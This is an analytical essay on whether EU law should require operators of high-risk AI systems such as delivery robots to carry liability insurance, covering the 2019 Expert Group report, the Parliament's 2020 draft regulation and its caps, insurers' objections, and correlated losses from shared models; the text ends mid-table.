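# Compulsory insurance for high-risk AI in the European Union's liability debates

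## What a duty to insure does, and when the 2019 Expert Group would impose one

Compulsory liability insurance is a legal duty to have insurance for harm to other people before carrying on an activity. Car owners in the European Union have this duty. Since 2017, EU institutions have debated whether operators of dangerous AI systems, such as delivery robots that share the pavement with pedestrians, should have it too.

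The European Parliament opened the debate in February 2017 with a resolution on robotics that called for insurance and a compensation fund. In November 2019, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, sixteen independent specialists whom the Commission had asked for advice, published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies*. On 20 October 2020, the Parliament adopted a draft regulation that included a duty to insure. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022 that left the question of compulsory insurance to a later review. It announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal, and has since done so. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament, traces most of this history.

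### Liability, insurance and the motor model

Under a liability policy, an insurer pays what the insured person owes to others for harm done to them. This is called third-party insurance, as opposed to the first-party cover people buy for their own house or health. The insurer therefore owes nothing unless the insured person is liable. By default, a loss stays with whoever suffers it. Fault-based liability moves the loss to another person only if that person acted carelessly or intentionally, which the Expert Group justified on the ground that such behaviour is objectionable and avoidable. Strict liability moves the loss to the person who controlled the risk, careless or not, because that person exposed others to the risk and benefited from doing so. In one of the group's examples, a factory robot that carries heavy parts leaves its path when its sensors malfunction, exits the building and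 runs into a passer-by. Under strict liability, the passer-by can recover compensation from the factory without proving that anyone there made a mistake.

Motor insurance is the usual model for a duty to insure. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009) requires each Member State to ensure that insurance covers civil liability for the use of vehicles based in its territory. EUR-Lex's official summary, *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*, gives the current minimum cover as €6.45 million per accident or €1.3 million per injured person for personal injury, and €1.3 million per accident for damage to property. Victims can claim directly against the insurer instead of pursuing the driver, and the insurer cannot refuse a claim on the grounds that the driver had no licence.

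A duty to insure and a direct claim would still leave victims of hit-and-run and uninsured drivers with nobody to pay them. Each Member State must therefore have a body, often called a guarantee fund, that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. It may not require victims to prove first that the driver cannot or will not pay. Since a 2021 amendment, Member States must also have a body that compensates victims when the insurer goes bankrupt. National law still determines whether the driver is liable. According to EUR-Lex, the Commission evaluated the directive in 2017 and concluded that it works well on the whole, with four areas to amend.

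### Why oblige anyone to insure

Faure (2006) pointed out in *Economic Criteria for Compulsory Insurance* that lawyers and economists defend duties to insure on different grounds. Lawyers want to protect victims when the liable person cannot pay. Economists worry that a person who will never pay the full cost of an accident has too little reason to prevent it or to stay out of the activity that could cause it.

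*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) set out an early form of the economic argument. Someone with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, since a court can take no more than that. Such a person has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, because seven-tenths of the premium for a $100,000 policy would cover losses they would otherwise never bear. The people least able to compensate their victims are therefore among the least likely to insure by choice, which is the main argument for making insurance compulsory.

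The following illustrative figures apply the reasoning in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005). An operator with €200,000 in assets runs an AI system that has a 1% chance each year of causing €2 million in harm, for which the operator is strictly liable. Expected harm is €20,000 a year. A precaution that costs €5,000 a year would halve the chance of harm, saving society an expected €10,000 a year. But the operator can lose no more than €200,000, so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss only from €2,000 to €1,000 a year. It therefore has no financial incentive to take the precaution.

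Now suppose that the operator must buy full cover, at a price equal to the claims the insurer expects to pay.

| | Yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | €20,000 | €15,000 | Worth taking |
| Operator without insurance | €2,000 | €6,000 | Not taken |
| Operator whose premium tracks the risk | €20,000 | €15,000 | Taken |
| Operator whose premium ignores precautions | €20,000 | €25,000 | Not taken |

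If the premium tracks the risk, the operator's costs match society's and its incentive to take precautions returns. A flat premium that ignores precautions leaves a weaker incentive than no insurance at all, because the uninsured operator could at least save €1,000 by taking them, while the insured one saves nothing. But even a flat premium ensures that the victim receives the full €2 million, and it makes the operator weigh €20,000 a year instead of €2,000 when deciding whether to run the system at all. Shavell also noted the opposite error, in which the duty shuts out some people who cannot afford the premium even though their activity is worth more than the harm it risks.

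Whether liability is fault-based or strict also affects the result. If courts treated failure to take the €5,000 precaution as careless, taking it would free the operator from liability altogether under a fault-based rule, but would only make liability less likely under a strict one. On the same figures, an uninsured operator would take the precaution once its assets passed €500,000 under the fault-based rule, or €1 million under the strict one. The operator with €200,000 would take it under neither. Shavell had shown that insolvency weakens incentives less under fault-based liability. Faure concluded that strict liability is efficient only if it is combined with some guarantee of solvency, such as compulsory insurance.

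The economic case for a duty therefore depends on what insurers can observe. They can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but have more trouble finding out how well it trains its staff. Faure cited research by Cohen and Dehejia in which compulsory motor insurance in the United States led to more traffic deaths, apparently because insured drivers took less care. This weakens the case for using motor insurance as a model, but only as far as incentives are concerned, since victims are still better off with an insurer to pay them. For AI, what insurers can observe would depend largely on data. The Expert Group observed that insurers have traditionally priced risks from past claims, but it expected more of them to use detailed data that systems log or stream as they run. An insurer without access to such data would have to charge something close to the flat premium in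 the table.

### The Expert Group's test

In finding [33], the Expert Group said that mandatory liability insurance may be more suitable the more frequent or severe the harm a technology might cause, and the less likely the operator is to be able to compensate victims itself. In the explanatory pages, the Group called a duty to insure most advisable where the risk is highly significant, because single losses are large or numerous, and the people who create it probably could not pay all their victims from their own funds or other financial security. Severity alone is not enough, because a large company may be able to cover even heavy losses without an insurer.

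The group rejected an automatic link between strict liability and compulsory insurance. It acknowledged that statutes imposing strict liability often include a duty to insure, and gave the two usual reasons, protecting victims and internalising costs (making those who run an activity bear what it costs others). But it wanted legislators to analyse carefully whether the duty is needed before adding it. This is compatible with Faure's argument that strict liability needs a guarantee of solvency, since an operator with ample assets can pay claims without insurance.

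The Expert Group proposed strict liability only for technologies that may typically cause significant harm in non-private environments, which for the time being meant mainly vehicles, drones and robots of a certain weight and speed in public spaces. Smart home appliances would normally fall outside it, and so might stationary surgical or industrial robots, where few people are at risk and other compensation rules already protect them. The group would require insurance for only some of the technologies subject to strict liability. It noted that insurers consider compulsory schemes best suited to transport, industries with a high potential for personal injury or environmental harm, hazardous activities and certain professions.

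A duty to insure must also specify who buys the policy. The group placed strict liability on the operator, the person who controls the risk of running the technology and benefits from it. A self-driving car may have two operators. Its owner, the "frontend" operator, decides when and where it goes, while a company that continuously updates its software and maps is the "backend" operator. Liability should then fall on whichever has more control. The experts suggested that a legislator could avoid uncertainty by naming the responsible party in advance. For highly automated cars, that might be the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register. The provider would take out the insurance and pass on the premiums through its fees.

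The second half of finding [33] is hard to apply because legislators write duties for classes of activity, and operators within a class differ in their ability to pay. A start-up and a supermarket chain, for example, may run the same delivery robot. To address this problem for industrial permits, Faure had proposed letting the licensing authority decide case by case how much security an operator must show and in what form. The Expert Group cited his article but did not say who would judge an AI operator's ability to pay.

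The Expert Group argued that an insurance scheme cannot replace clear and fair liability rules, partly because insurers need those rules to recover money from others who share the blame.

### When nobody will sell cover

A duty to insure can also stop a technology altogether. If an operator must show proof of insurance before it deploys a system, and no insurer will underwrite the risk, the duty amounts to a ban. The Expert Group thought this quite likely with new technologies, because insurers have no experience from which to calculate the risk. Faure had made the more general point that a duty to insure in effect makes the insurer the licensor of the activity.

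Past duties have had mixed results. Faure reported that Germany's Environmental Liability Act of 1990, which required owners of hazardous installations to show insurance or other financial guarantees, seems to have had problems with the supply of cover. In the United States, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 prompted the market to develop new financial and insurance products, and industry met the requirement without trouble. Faure thought stronger competition among American insurers probably explained the difference. Two statutes cannot settle the matter, but they show that a lack of policies when a law passes does not reliably predict what insurers will offer later.

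The Expert Group offered two remedies where no insurance market exists. One is to cap liability at a fixed, regularly adjusted amount, so that the insurer knows the most it can lose. In the earlier illustration, a cap of €1 million would halve the premium but leave the victims €1 million short. The precaution would then save the operator exactly the €5,000 it costs, so any lower cap would remove the financial reason to take it. The other remedy is to let operators provide cover other than by insurance. This suits a company with assets to pledge but does little for the operator with €200,000, the kind that finding [33] focuses on. The experts added in a footnote that the state may have to share the burden of extremely high or catastrophic losses, as with nuclear power in the United States.

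Where a legislator does impose the duty, the Expert Group recommended three additions, all with counterparts in motor insurance:

- The insurer should have recourse, a right to recover what it has paid from the person who caused the harm.
- Victims should perhaps have a direct claim against the insurer, at least where the risk resembles that of road traffic.
- A compensation fund should pay for harm from unidentified or uninsured technology, with Article 10 of the motor directive as a possible template.

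The recourse proposal needed more than the single sentence it received. An insurer that could always reclaim its payments from the customer would be lending money, and the customer would have bought no protection. Recourse has a narrower purpose in Faure's account of existing schemes. The insurer must pay the victim even if the customer broke the terms of the policy, and it then recovers the money from the customer if the customer is solvent.

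### Bertolini and Episcopo's criticism

Bertolini and Episcopo (2021), in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, agreed with most of what the group had written on insurance and funds but complained that it had said too little about the conditions in which either would work. They argued that compulsory insurance may be inadequate if a technology's risks are too high or too hard to calculate, or if it has too few users for insurers to spread the losses. In such cases they preferred no-fault compensation funds, which pay victims without requiring them to establish anyone's liability. Taxpayers or private schemes could finance these funds, possibly in combination with caps on liability.

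This criticism is partly unfair to the text. The Expert Group had itself warned that insurers may refuse risks they cannot calculate; the critics added the point about too few users. They also wrote that the group would use funds only for harm caused by unidentified or uninsured wrongdoers, but it had suggested a second use. Victims of hacking often cannot find out who attacked them, so the experts proposed that people who suffer serious personal injury through cybercrime might receive compensation without proof of fault, as victims of violent crime do.

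On the main point, though, Bertolini and Episcopo are right. Finding [34] allows for funds wherever victims have a valid claim that nobody can satisfy, which would include claims against any insolvent operator. The explanation beneath it is much narrower. In it, the experts saw no need for new kinds of funds as long as the liability rules function properly, and they limited the motor-style fund to areas with compulsory insurance. That leaves out the victim of an operator who has few assets and is under no duty to insure because no insurer would sell a policy, a situation the group had foreseen one page earlier.

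The critics also objected that the group's threshold for strict liability never specified how severe or how frequent harm must be, and this objection applies equally to finding [33]. Nor did the group suggest a minimum sum to insure or say who would pay into a fund. Its task was to supply principles, and a legislator could borrow much of the missing detail from the motor directive. But the motor insurance model does not address a risk that insurers decline to cover, because its guarantee funds deal with the rare driver who has no policy, in a market where everyone else can buy one.

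## The case for a duty to insure: the European Parliament's draft law

In its resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) suggested compulsory insurance as a way to deal with the difficulty of deciding who is to blame when an increasingly autonomous robot does damage. Motor insurance covers drivers' mistakes, whereas the robot scheme would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible. The annex suggested that producers could buy the insurance. A fund would pay where no cover existed, and contributors might have their liability limited in return. The Parliament nevertheless insisted that, except in cases of property damage, no future law should restrict what victims can recover merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. On the day of the vote, insurers objected to a "blanket compulsory insurance scheme", as EUbusiness reported in *Concerns raised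 over European Parliament robotics report* (2017).

By 2020 the Parliament had moved the main burden from producers to operators. Its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's summary.

### Bystanders, car owners and public trust

The Parliament's 2020 argument starts with people in a public square or a neighbouring house. They often do not know that an AI system is operating near them and have no contract with its operator. Under existing law they would usually have to prove that the operator was careless, which the Parliament thought might be very hard. It contrasted them with hospital patients and with customers at a sales demonstration in a small shop, who have normally agreed to the system's use beforehand.

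The Parliament compared the operator to the owner of a car. It reasoned that both expose other people to a risk they control, so both should be liable for it without proof of fault. It also argued that all operators of high-risk systems should hold liability insurance, because these systems could do significant harm and the motor directive already requires vehicle owners to insure. It added that proper cover is essential for public trust in a new technology that may hurt people.

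The bystander argument is a good reason for strict liability, but it does not by itself justify a duty to insure. A passer-by knocked down by a supermarket chain's robot will probably be compensated whether or not the chain is insured. The argument leaves out the operator's inability to pay, which was half of the Expert Group's test. The Parliament did address inability to pay elsewhere in the draft. The operator of an ordinary AI system would have to pay for harm caused by a hacker who is untraceable or penniless, and operators who share liability would have to cover each other's shortfalls. But the Parliament never applied this concern to the lone operator with few assets, for whom the comparison with car owners works best. On trust, the resolution cites no evidence that insurance makes people more willing to accept a technology.

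### Which systems count as high-risk

Article 3(c) of the draft regulation defines high risk as an autonomously operating AI system's significant potential to cause harm "in a manner that is random and goes beyond what can reasonably be expected". Whether the potential is significant depends on the harm's severity and likelihood, how far the system makes its own decisions, and how and where people use it.

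The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also uses the term "high-risk", but for a different and wider class of systems. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, point out that the Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act classed recruitment systems as high-risk. Such a system can treat an applicant unfairly, but it does not injure strangers at random, so it would fit poorly into the Parliament's definition. Bertolini later called for strict liability for high-risk systems in the AI Act's sense, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*. If legislators applied the Parliament's duty to insure to that class, employers would have to insure their recruitment software.

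Under the Parliament's draft, a system would count as high-risk only if it appeared in an exhaustive annex, which the Commission would review at least every six months. The annex to the adopted text is empty, so the duty to insure would have applied to nobody until someone added systems to it. The Commission never did, since it left compulsory insurance out of its own 2022 proposal.

Operators of unlisted systems would remain under fault-based liability, but they would have to prove that they had taken care. Paragraph 21 of the resolution makes an exception for an unlisted system that repeatedly causes serious harm. Its operator would be strictly liable, and if the Commission then listed the system, the listing would take effect from the first proven incident. The operator would have had no duty to insure at the time of that incident, and any insurer who had sold it a policy would have set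 the premium for fault-based liability. The exception does not appear in the articles of the draft regulation.

### Who must insure, and for what

Article 4(1) makes operators of listed systems strictly liable. Under Article 4(3), operators cannot escape liability by arguing that they took due care or that the system acted autonomously. Their only defence is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster.

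Article 4(4) creates two duties to insure. A supermarket that sends out delivery robots is a frontend operator and would have to insure their operation. The company that continuously updates the robots' navigation software is a backend operator and would need business or product liability insurance for its services. Each policy would have to match the compensation the regulation provides for. Existing compulsory insurance would satisfy the duty if it covered the same amounts, so the owner of a self-driving car could probably rely on motor insurance.

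The draft law may not require every backend operator to insure. Under Article 11, a backend operator who is also the producer falls under the Product Liability Directive (PLD), the EU law that makes producers strictly liable for defective products but does not require them to insure. A company that builds a robot and keeps updating it might therefore escape the duty, while a company that only updates it would not. Article 4(4) refers to product liability insurance, which suggests that the drafters meant to include both. Wagner (2021), in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the concept of a backend operator creates needless friction with the PLD.

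The draft also omits the feature of motor insurance that helps victims most, a direct claim against the insurer. Article 12(4) applies only after the insurer has paid, when it takes over the victim's claims against anyone else who is liable. Victims could sue the insurer only if national law allowed it. The draft sets no penalty for running a listed system without insurance and names no authority to check that operators are insured.

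### What changed between May and October 2020

Axel Voss, a German member of the centre-right EPP group, prepared the draft as the Parliament's rapporteur. His *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020) was narrower than the version the Parliament adopted five months later.

| | Voss's draft, May 2020 | Adopted text, October 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Deployers (roughly, frontend operators) | Frontend and backend operators |
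| Systems listed | Five kinds | None |
| Cap for death or injury | €10 million | €2 million |
| Cap for property damage | €2 million | €1 million, which also covers some economic loss from immaterial harm |
| Accepted in place of a new policy | Existing compulsory insurance | Existing compulsory insurance or voluntary corporate insurance funds |
| Who should close gaps in cover | The insurance market | The Commission, working with insurers |

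Voss listed five kinds of high-risk system: drones, highly automated vehicles, autonomous traffic management systems, autonomous robots and autonomous machines for cleaning public places. "Autonomous robots" is vague, but most operators could at least have used the list to tell whether they needed insurance. He left backend operators under the rules for producers, which would have avoided Wagner's objection.

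The two texts differ most on the market. Voss observed that European insurers were already developing cover for one area after another as the technology advanced, despite the lack of data on past claims. He expected insurers to supply any new kind of policy that operators needed. He thought advocates were using hypothetical scenarios to lobby for public schemes.

The Parliament kept his rejection of a publicly funded EU fund but did not share his confidence in the market. It thought leaving mandatory insurance entirely to the market would probably produce a single standard product at disproportionately high premiums, and would encourage operators to choose the cheapest policy over the best one. It wanted the Commission and insurers to work out together how data and new models could make adequate cover affordable.

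The worry about cheap policies is sound, and a duty to insure makes the problem worse. Someone who buys cover only because the law requires it has little reason to care how well it protects strangers. The motor directive prevents insurers from using certain exclusions against victims. The Parliament's draft sets the amount of cover but does not restrict exclusions, so an operator could comply with a policy that excludes the circumstances where accidents are most likely.

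### Four victims and one cap

Suppose a listed delivery robot runs into a bus queue and injures four people, each of whom loses €1.5 million in medical costs and earnings. Their losses total €6 million.

| Rule | Total | Each victim |
|---|---|---|
| Voss's draft | €6 million | €1.5 million |
| Adopted text, Article 5(2) | €2 million | €500,000 |
| Adopted text, if the cap applied per person | €6 million | €1.5 million |
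| Car policy with today's minimum cover per accident | €6 million | €1.5 million |
| Car policy with today's minimum cover per victim | €5.2 million | €1.3 million |

The adopted text supports two readings. Article 5(1) sets a €2 million maximum for death or injury of "an affected person", and according to recital 16 the ceiling can be low because it concerns the harm to a single person from a single operation. On the first reading, all four victims would recover in full. But under Article 5(2), if the combined compensation for several victims of the same operation exceeds that maximum, each victim's share is reduced proportionally to bring the total within the limit. On this second reading, the victims would recover a third of their losses.

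The drafting history suggests how this happened. Voss had written Article 5(1) as a maximum total for "one or several persons", and his Article 5(2) divided that total among them. The Parliament rewrote the first paragraph and the recital to refer to one person, reduced the amount by four-fifths, and kept the second paragraph word for word. It may well have intended a cap per person. But Article 5(2) is part of the operative text and would have no purpose if each victim had a separate maximum, so a court would probably apply it. Article 6(2) appears to contain another slip inherited from Voss, because it places compensation for non-fatal injuries under the lower cap for property. Read literally, it would reduce the four victims' compensation to €250,000 each.

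The victims would have few other ways to recover the missing €1 million each. Article 2(3) preserves claims based on contract and on product liability, among others, but people in a bus queue have no contract with the supermarket, and a product liability claim requires a defect. The article does not mention ordinary claims for carelessness under national law. Victims of an unlisted system could be better off, because national law would determine their compensation, and if it set no limit, an operator unable to disprove fault would owe them full compensation. The cap would thus apply to precisely the systems the Parliament considered most dangerous. This is hard to reconcile with recital 5, which says that victims need a right to full compensation, or with the Parliament's 2017 position.

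Article 5(2) appeals to insurers because it limits what they could owe for injuries from one operation to €2 million, however many people are hurt. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, expected claims are €20,000 under Article 5(2) and €60,000 under Voss's draft. The lower figure fits the Parliament's wish that premiums should not obstruct innovation. But the other €40,000 of expected harm falls on the victims, which weakens the operator's incentive to take care, as any cap does. If the cap instead applied per person, the insurer's exposure would grow with the number of people hurt, so it could not price the policy with confidence until someone settled whether the cap was per person or per operation. The draft does not define "operation" either. If one faulty update sent a hundred robots off course, the insurer could face a hundred separate caps.

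The draft law was modelled on motor insurance, but its total limit for injuries was less than a third of the minimum motor cover per claim. At the time of the vote, the European Commission (2016) had set that cover at €6.07 million per claim or €1.22 million per victim. The current minimums on EUR-Lex are slightly higher. They set only what the policy must cover, and a driver may owe more under national law, whereas Article 5 of the draft limits the operator's liability itself.

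Faure and Li saw no need to combine compulsory insurance with a cap on liability. A legislator could leave liability unlimited and require insurance only up to a fixed amount. The insurer would then know its maximum payout, and victims could still pursue a solvent operator for the rest.

### Is high risk the right test?

Faure and Li's main objection is that a high-risk activity does not necessarily create a risk of insolvency. Like the Expert Group, they would require financial security only where an activity could cause serious damage and the liable party might be unable to pay for it. They give the example of a robot waiter that collapses in a restaurant. The owner can probably pay for a guest's ruined dress, but if the robot burns several guests, the damages could exceed the owner's assets, and there may be a case for compulsory cover. They found that the Parliament had defined its high-risk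 category to decide who should be strictly liable, then used the same category to decide who must insure.

This criticism is largely right, and the caps strengthen it. The draft treats an operator with €10 million in assets the same as one with €200,000. The first could pay €2 million to the victims in the bus queue without an insurer, so by Faure and Li's test there would be little reason to make it buy a policy. For the second, the duty would make a large difference even under the strict reading of Article 5, because each victim would receive €500,000 instead of €50,000.

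The exhaustive list partly answers the objection. Faure and Li wanted security to depend on evidence about particular technologies, and the Commission would have added systems to the annex type by type, with advice from a standing committee of national experts and stakeholders. Their example of a high-risk system unlikely to bankrupt anyone was recruitment software, which comes from the AI Act and would probably never have entered the Parliament's list. However, the listing criteria in Article 3(c) concern only the system and its use, so they would not have required the Commission to consider whether typical operators could pay.

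Faure and Li also criticised the Parliament for concentrating on insurance. Treaties on nuclear liability accept other financial security, and the Commission's guidance on storing carbon dioxide underground mentions options such as bank guarantees and escrow accounts. Shipowners cover oil pollution through mutual associations, and many hospitals share malpractice risks similarly. Because members of such groups can monitor one another, these arrangements may work better than insurance when an outside insurer knows little about the risk. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill but paid enormous sums from its own resources. Article 4(4) partly addresses this criticism by accepting "voluntary corporate insurance funds", which could include some mutual arrangements. But the funds must already exist, and the article does not mention bank guarantees or pledged assets.

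The resolution is inconsistent about who should buy the policy. Recital 22 calls for an investigation of how liability could be insured and favours tying the policy to the product instead of to whoever is liable, but Article 4(4) requires separate cover from each operator. The recital is close to the view of Faure and Li, who thought it needlessly expensive to make every potentially liable party insure and preferred to attach one policy to the activity, as with cars. After an accident involving a self-driving car, the victim can claim from the car's insurer, which can then seek to recover the payment from the software developer if the software was at fault. Bertolini has likewise proposed a single responsible operator.

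The same recital encourages Member States to set up special compensation funds in exceptional cases. These funds could help after a mass accident in which compensation far exceeds the caps, or when a system causes harm before the Commission has listed it. The four people in the bus queue might qualify if their government chose to create such a fund. The recital does not provide for victims of operators who ignore the duty to insure, although motor guarantee funds protect victims of uninsured drivers.

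Insurers might still refuse to sell cover at all. Faure and Li would impose a duty only once enough cover was available. Paragraph 24 of the resolution they criticised noted that high-risk systems were still very rare and that the discussion mostly concerned the future, and recital 22 accepted that the insurance market would need time to adapt. New listings would take effect six months after adoption, and the Commission would review the whole regulation after three years, using accident statistics and figures on what insurers had paid. If no insurer offered cover within the six months, however, the operator would have to stop operating the system. Article 4(2) allows the Commission to remove a type of system from the list only when that type no longer poses a high risk, so a shortage of insurance would not be a ground for lifting the duty.

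## The insurers' case against, and whether advanced AI can be insured

Insurers have opposed compulsory insurance for AI since 2017, even though it would bring them new customers. Their main representative in Brussels is Insurance Europe, a federation of national insurance associations whose member companies account for about 95% of Europe's premium income.

Insurance Europe does not object to compulsory insurance as such. The federation's *Liability issues* lists five conditions under which such insurance can work: sufficient data, sufficient similarity in the risks, enough insurance capacity, adequate competition, and enough reinsurance (the cover insurers buy for themselves). If these conditions are not met, the federation expects higher premiums, insufficient or no cover, and businesses that cannot operate.

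### From "not yet" to withdrawal

Insurance Europe told the Commission in its *Response to EC White Paper on AI consultation* (2020) that existing liability law was fit for purpose and that changing it could affect the cost and availability of insurance. By February 2021 the federation wanted legislators to wait until they better understood the risks of AI in each line of business, according to its *New paper outlines European insurance industry positions on liability and artificial intelligence* (2021).

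The Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI Liability Directive (AILD) left compulsory insurance to a later review. Insurance Europe objected to that prospect, calling compulsory AI insurance "a truly counter-productive move", but at first it asked only for amendments. On 31 October 2024, it called on the Commission to withdraw the proposal (Insurance Europe, 2024). The federation repeated the call in January 2025, adding that the EU should first see how the newly revised Product Liability Directive worked. The Commission announced the next month that it would drop the AILD. Compulsory insurance was a secondary issue for the federation, which complained mainly that the proposal's scope and its relationship to the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive were unclear. It also expected more litigation, because the proposal would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to prove.

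Insurers have a commercial interest in this position. Compulsory insurance would send them customers they would rather refuse, on terms written by legislators. They also lose money when liability expands, because many policies they have already sold do not mention AI and may therefore cover it.

That interest may explain why two arguments seem to conflict in Insurance Europe's August 2020 briefing, *The European insurance industry’s views on artificial intelligence*. The federation wrote that compulsory insurance would not work because the risks were too varied and there was too little data, but it rejected a compensation fund because insurers were "fully able to provide protection for AI creators and operators". Both claims can be true if insurers choose their customers, but victims of the operators they turn down would then have neither an insurer nor a fund to pay them.

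### The objections and the best replies

Insurers object that they have too little data on past losses to design and price policies for AI. The best counterexample is American nuclear insurers, who have had very few accidents to learn from and rely on inspections by their own engineers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes a 1981 study that calculated from their premiums that they were assuming about one serious accident per 400 reactor years. A government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Having few past losses therefore does not rule out sensible pricing, provided that insurers can examine what they insure. Insurance Europe itself suggested a helpful measure in 2020, when it told the Commission that tracking software updates would show which version was running at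 the time of an accident.

Insurers object that AI's uses are too varied for one policy. This is a good objection to a single duty to insure all AI, but a weak one to the Parliament's approach of listing one type of system at a time. Pavement delivery robots, for example, have at least as much in common with each other as the mopeds and lorries that motor insurers cover.

The Parliament's draft did not oblige any insurer to sell cover, so insurers could still have refused customers and set their own prices. The objection that compulsory insurance takes away insurers' freedom to set terms would be stronger against a law that also banned exclusions, as the motor directive does in part.

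One objection to compulsory insurance is that it would lead to higher premiums. But premiums would make operators pay for harm that victims may now bear themselves, which is one purpose of the duty to insure. The objection is stronger where insurers charge extra because they are unsure of the risk, which Faure and Li call insurer ambiguity. As a rough guide, Trout puts the usual yearly price of technology liability insurance at 0.3% to 3% of the policy's maximum payout. At those rates, a €2 million policy would cost between €6,000 and €60,000 a year. An operator with a 1% yearly chance of causing €2 million in harm would have expected claims of €20,000 a year, well within that range.

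Insurance Europe also warns that operators might neglect prevention if an insurer will pay anyway. The voluntary policies its members sell carry the same risk, which the members limit with deductibles and safety conditions. An operator with few assets has little financial reason to take care even without insurance.

The federation points out that vehicle registers identify who must buy motor insurance, but no comparable source exists for AI operators, who work in many fields. Legislators could create a register for robots in public places when they add those robots to a list. Registering everyone who runs a piece of software would be much harder, because people can run it anywhere without telling an authority.

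The remaining objection is that insurers might not offer enough cover at a price operators can afford. The Expert Group had given the same warning, which can now be partly tested against evidence from 2025 and 2026.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Most of the evidence comes from the United States. Until recently, ordinary business policies there covered many AI losses because nobody had excluded them. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Whether this cover helps an injured passer-by depends on the type of policy.

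| Policy | What it normally pays for | Would it pay an injured passer-by? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial general liability | Injury and property damage suffered by third parties | Yes, if the policyholder is liable and no exclusion applies |
| Technology errors and omissions | Losses caused by faulty software or wrong information | Normally no |
| AI performance cover | Losses when a particular AI tool works less well than promised | No |

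In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, and the third removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for products and completed work. The insurer Berkley's "absolute" AI exclusion applies to policies that protect directors, professionals and fiduciaries, so it matters less to injured bystanders.

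*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, collects evidence on how far insurers have gone in excluding AI. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and The Information reported in April that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers do not necessarily use the exclusions that regulators approve, however. In July, the ISO's parent company told Insurance Journal that it did not yet know how many insurers were adopting its forms. A lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes expected rapid adoption, but thought some insurers would hesitate for fear of losing customers and others would cover AI for an extra premium.

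Some insurers already sell AI cover. According to CSIS, the specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Other sellers include Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works. The largest limits are between $25 million and $50 million per customer.

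These limits are far above the Parliament's €2 million cap for death or injury, but they don't help a victim whose type of loss the policy omits. Munich Re's mortgage policy would pay nothing to someone knocked over by a delivery robot. That person would still depend on general liability insurance, and the broadest ISO form removes bodily injury from that cover. The ISO forms apply only to generative AI, so they might exclude injuries caused by a robot that runs on a generative model but not those caused by one with older navigation software.

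Trout expects that several large insurers would compete to sell cover if a law required many AI companies to hold policies of about $100 million and allowed exclusions. Trout's employer would benefit from such a law, but the prediction is consistent with the coverage limits insurers already offer. It also suggests that Insurance Europe exaggerates the danger of a shortage of cover for ordinary robots. Exclusions make the policies easier to sell but less useful to victims. If legislators banned exclusions, Insurance Europe's warning of a shortage would become more plausible.

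### Why advanced AI is harder to insure

A robot that cleans a railway station is a fairly ordinary risk. After a few years, an insurer will know roughly how often such robots hit people, and their weight and speed limit the damage. The large AI models that thousands of businesses now build their products on differ in several ways.

AI systems change quickly, so last year's claims may be a poor guide to the risks of this year's version. Claims are also scarce. Reinsurance News reported that analysts at Evercore ISI knew of no insurance claims from failures of language models, though they still expected insurers to add more exclusions. Lawsuits are more common. A study by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal, found that AI-related cases increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025. But the largest groups it identified concerned patents, copyright and privacy, which are of little use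 in estimating how often AI will injure people.

Insurers also cannot easily find out which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the promised safeguards exist. According to CSIS, this is one of three criteria that generative AI fails outright among Berliner's nine, a standard test of insurability. The other two are the frequency of losses, which nobody can estimate well, and the largest possible loss.

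That loss could be very large. Trout estimates that a company could buy at most about $20 billion of cover, even across several policies, and existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure. The leading developers have far less cover. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI could obtain only about $300 million.

### One thousand operators and one fault

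The most serious difficulty is that systems using the same model may all fail at once. For example, an insurer might cover 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance per year of a €2 million claim. It would expect an average of ten claims a year, totalling €20 million.

If the failures are independent, total claims will be close to €20 million in most years and will exceed €40 million only about once in 670 years. If all the operators use the same model and a single fault would make them all fail, claims still average €20 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and €2 billion in the other.

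The insurer must hold enough money to pay claims in the bad year, and investors expect a return on that money. If they want 5% a year on whatever the insurer holds beyond its expected claims, and we ignore other costs, the premiums would be roughly as follows.

| How the operators can fail | Bad year the insurer prepares for | Yearly premium per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | €40 million | €21,000 |
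| In four equal groups, each using a different model | €500 million | €44,000 |
| All together | €2 billion | €119,000 |

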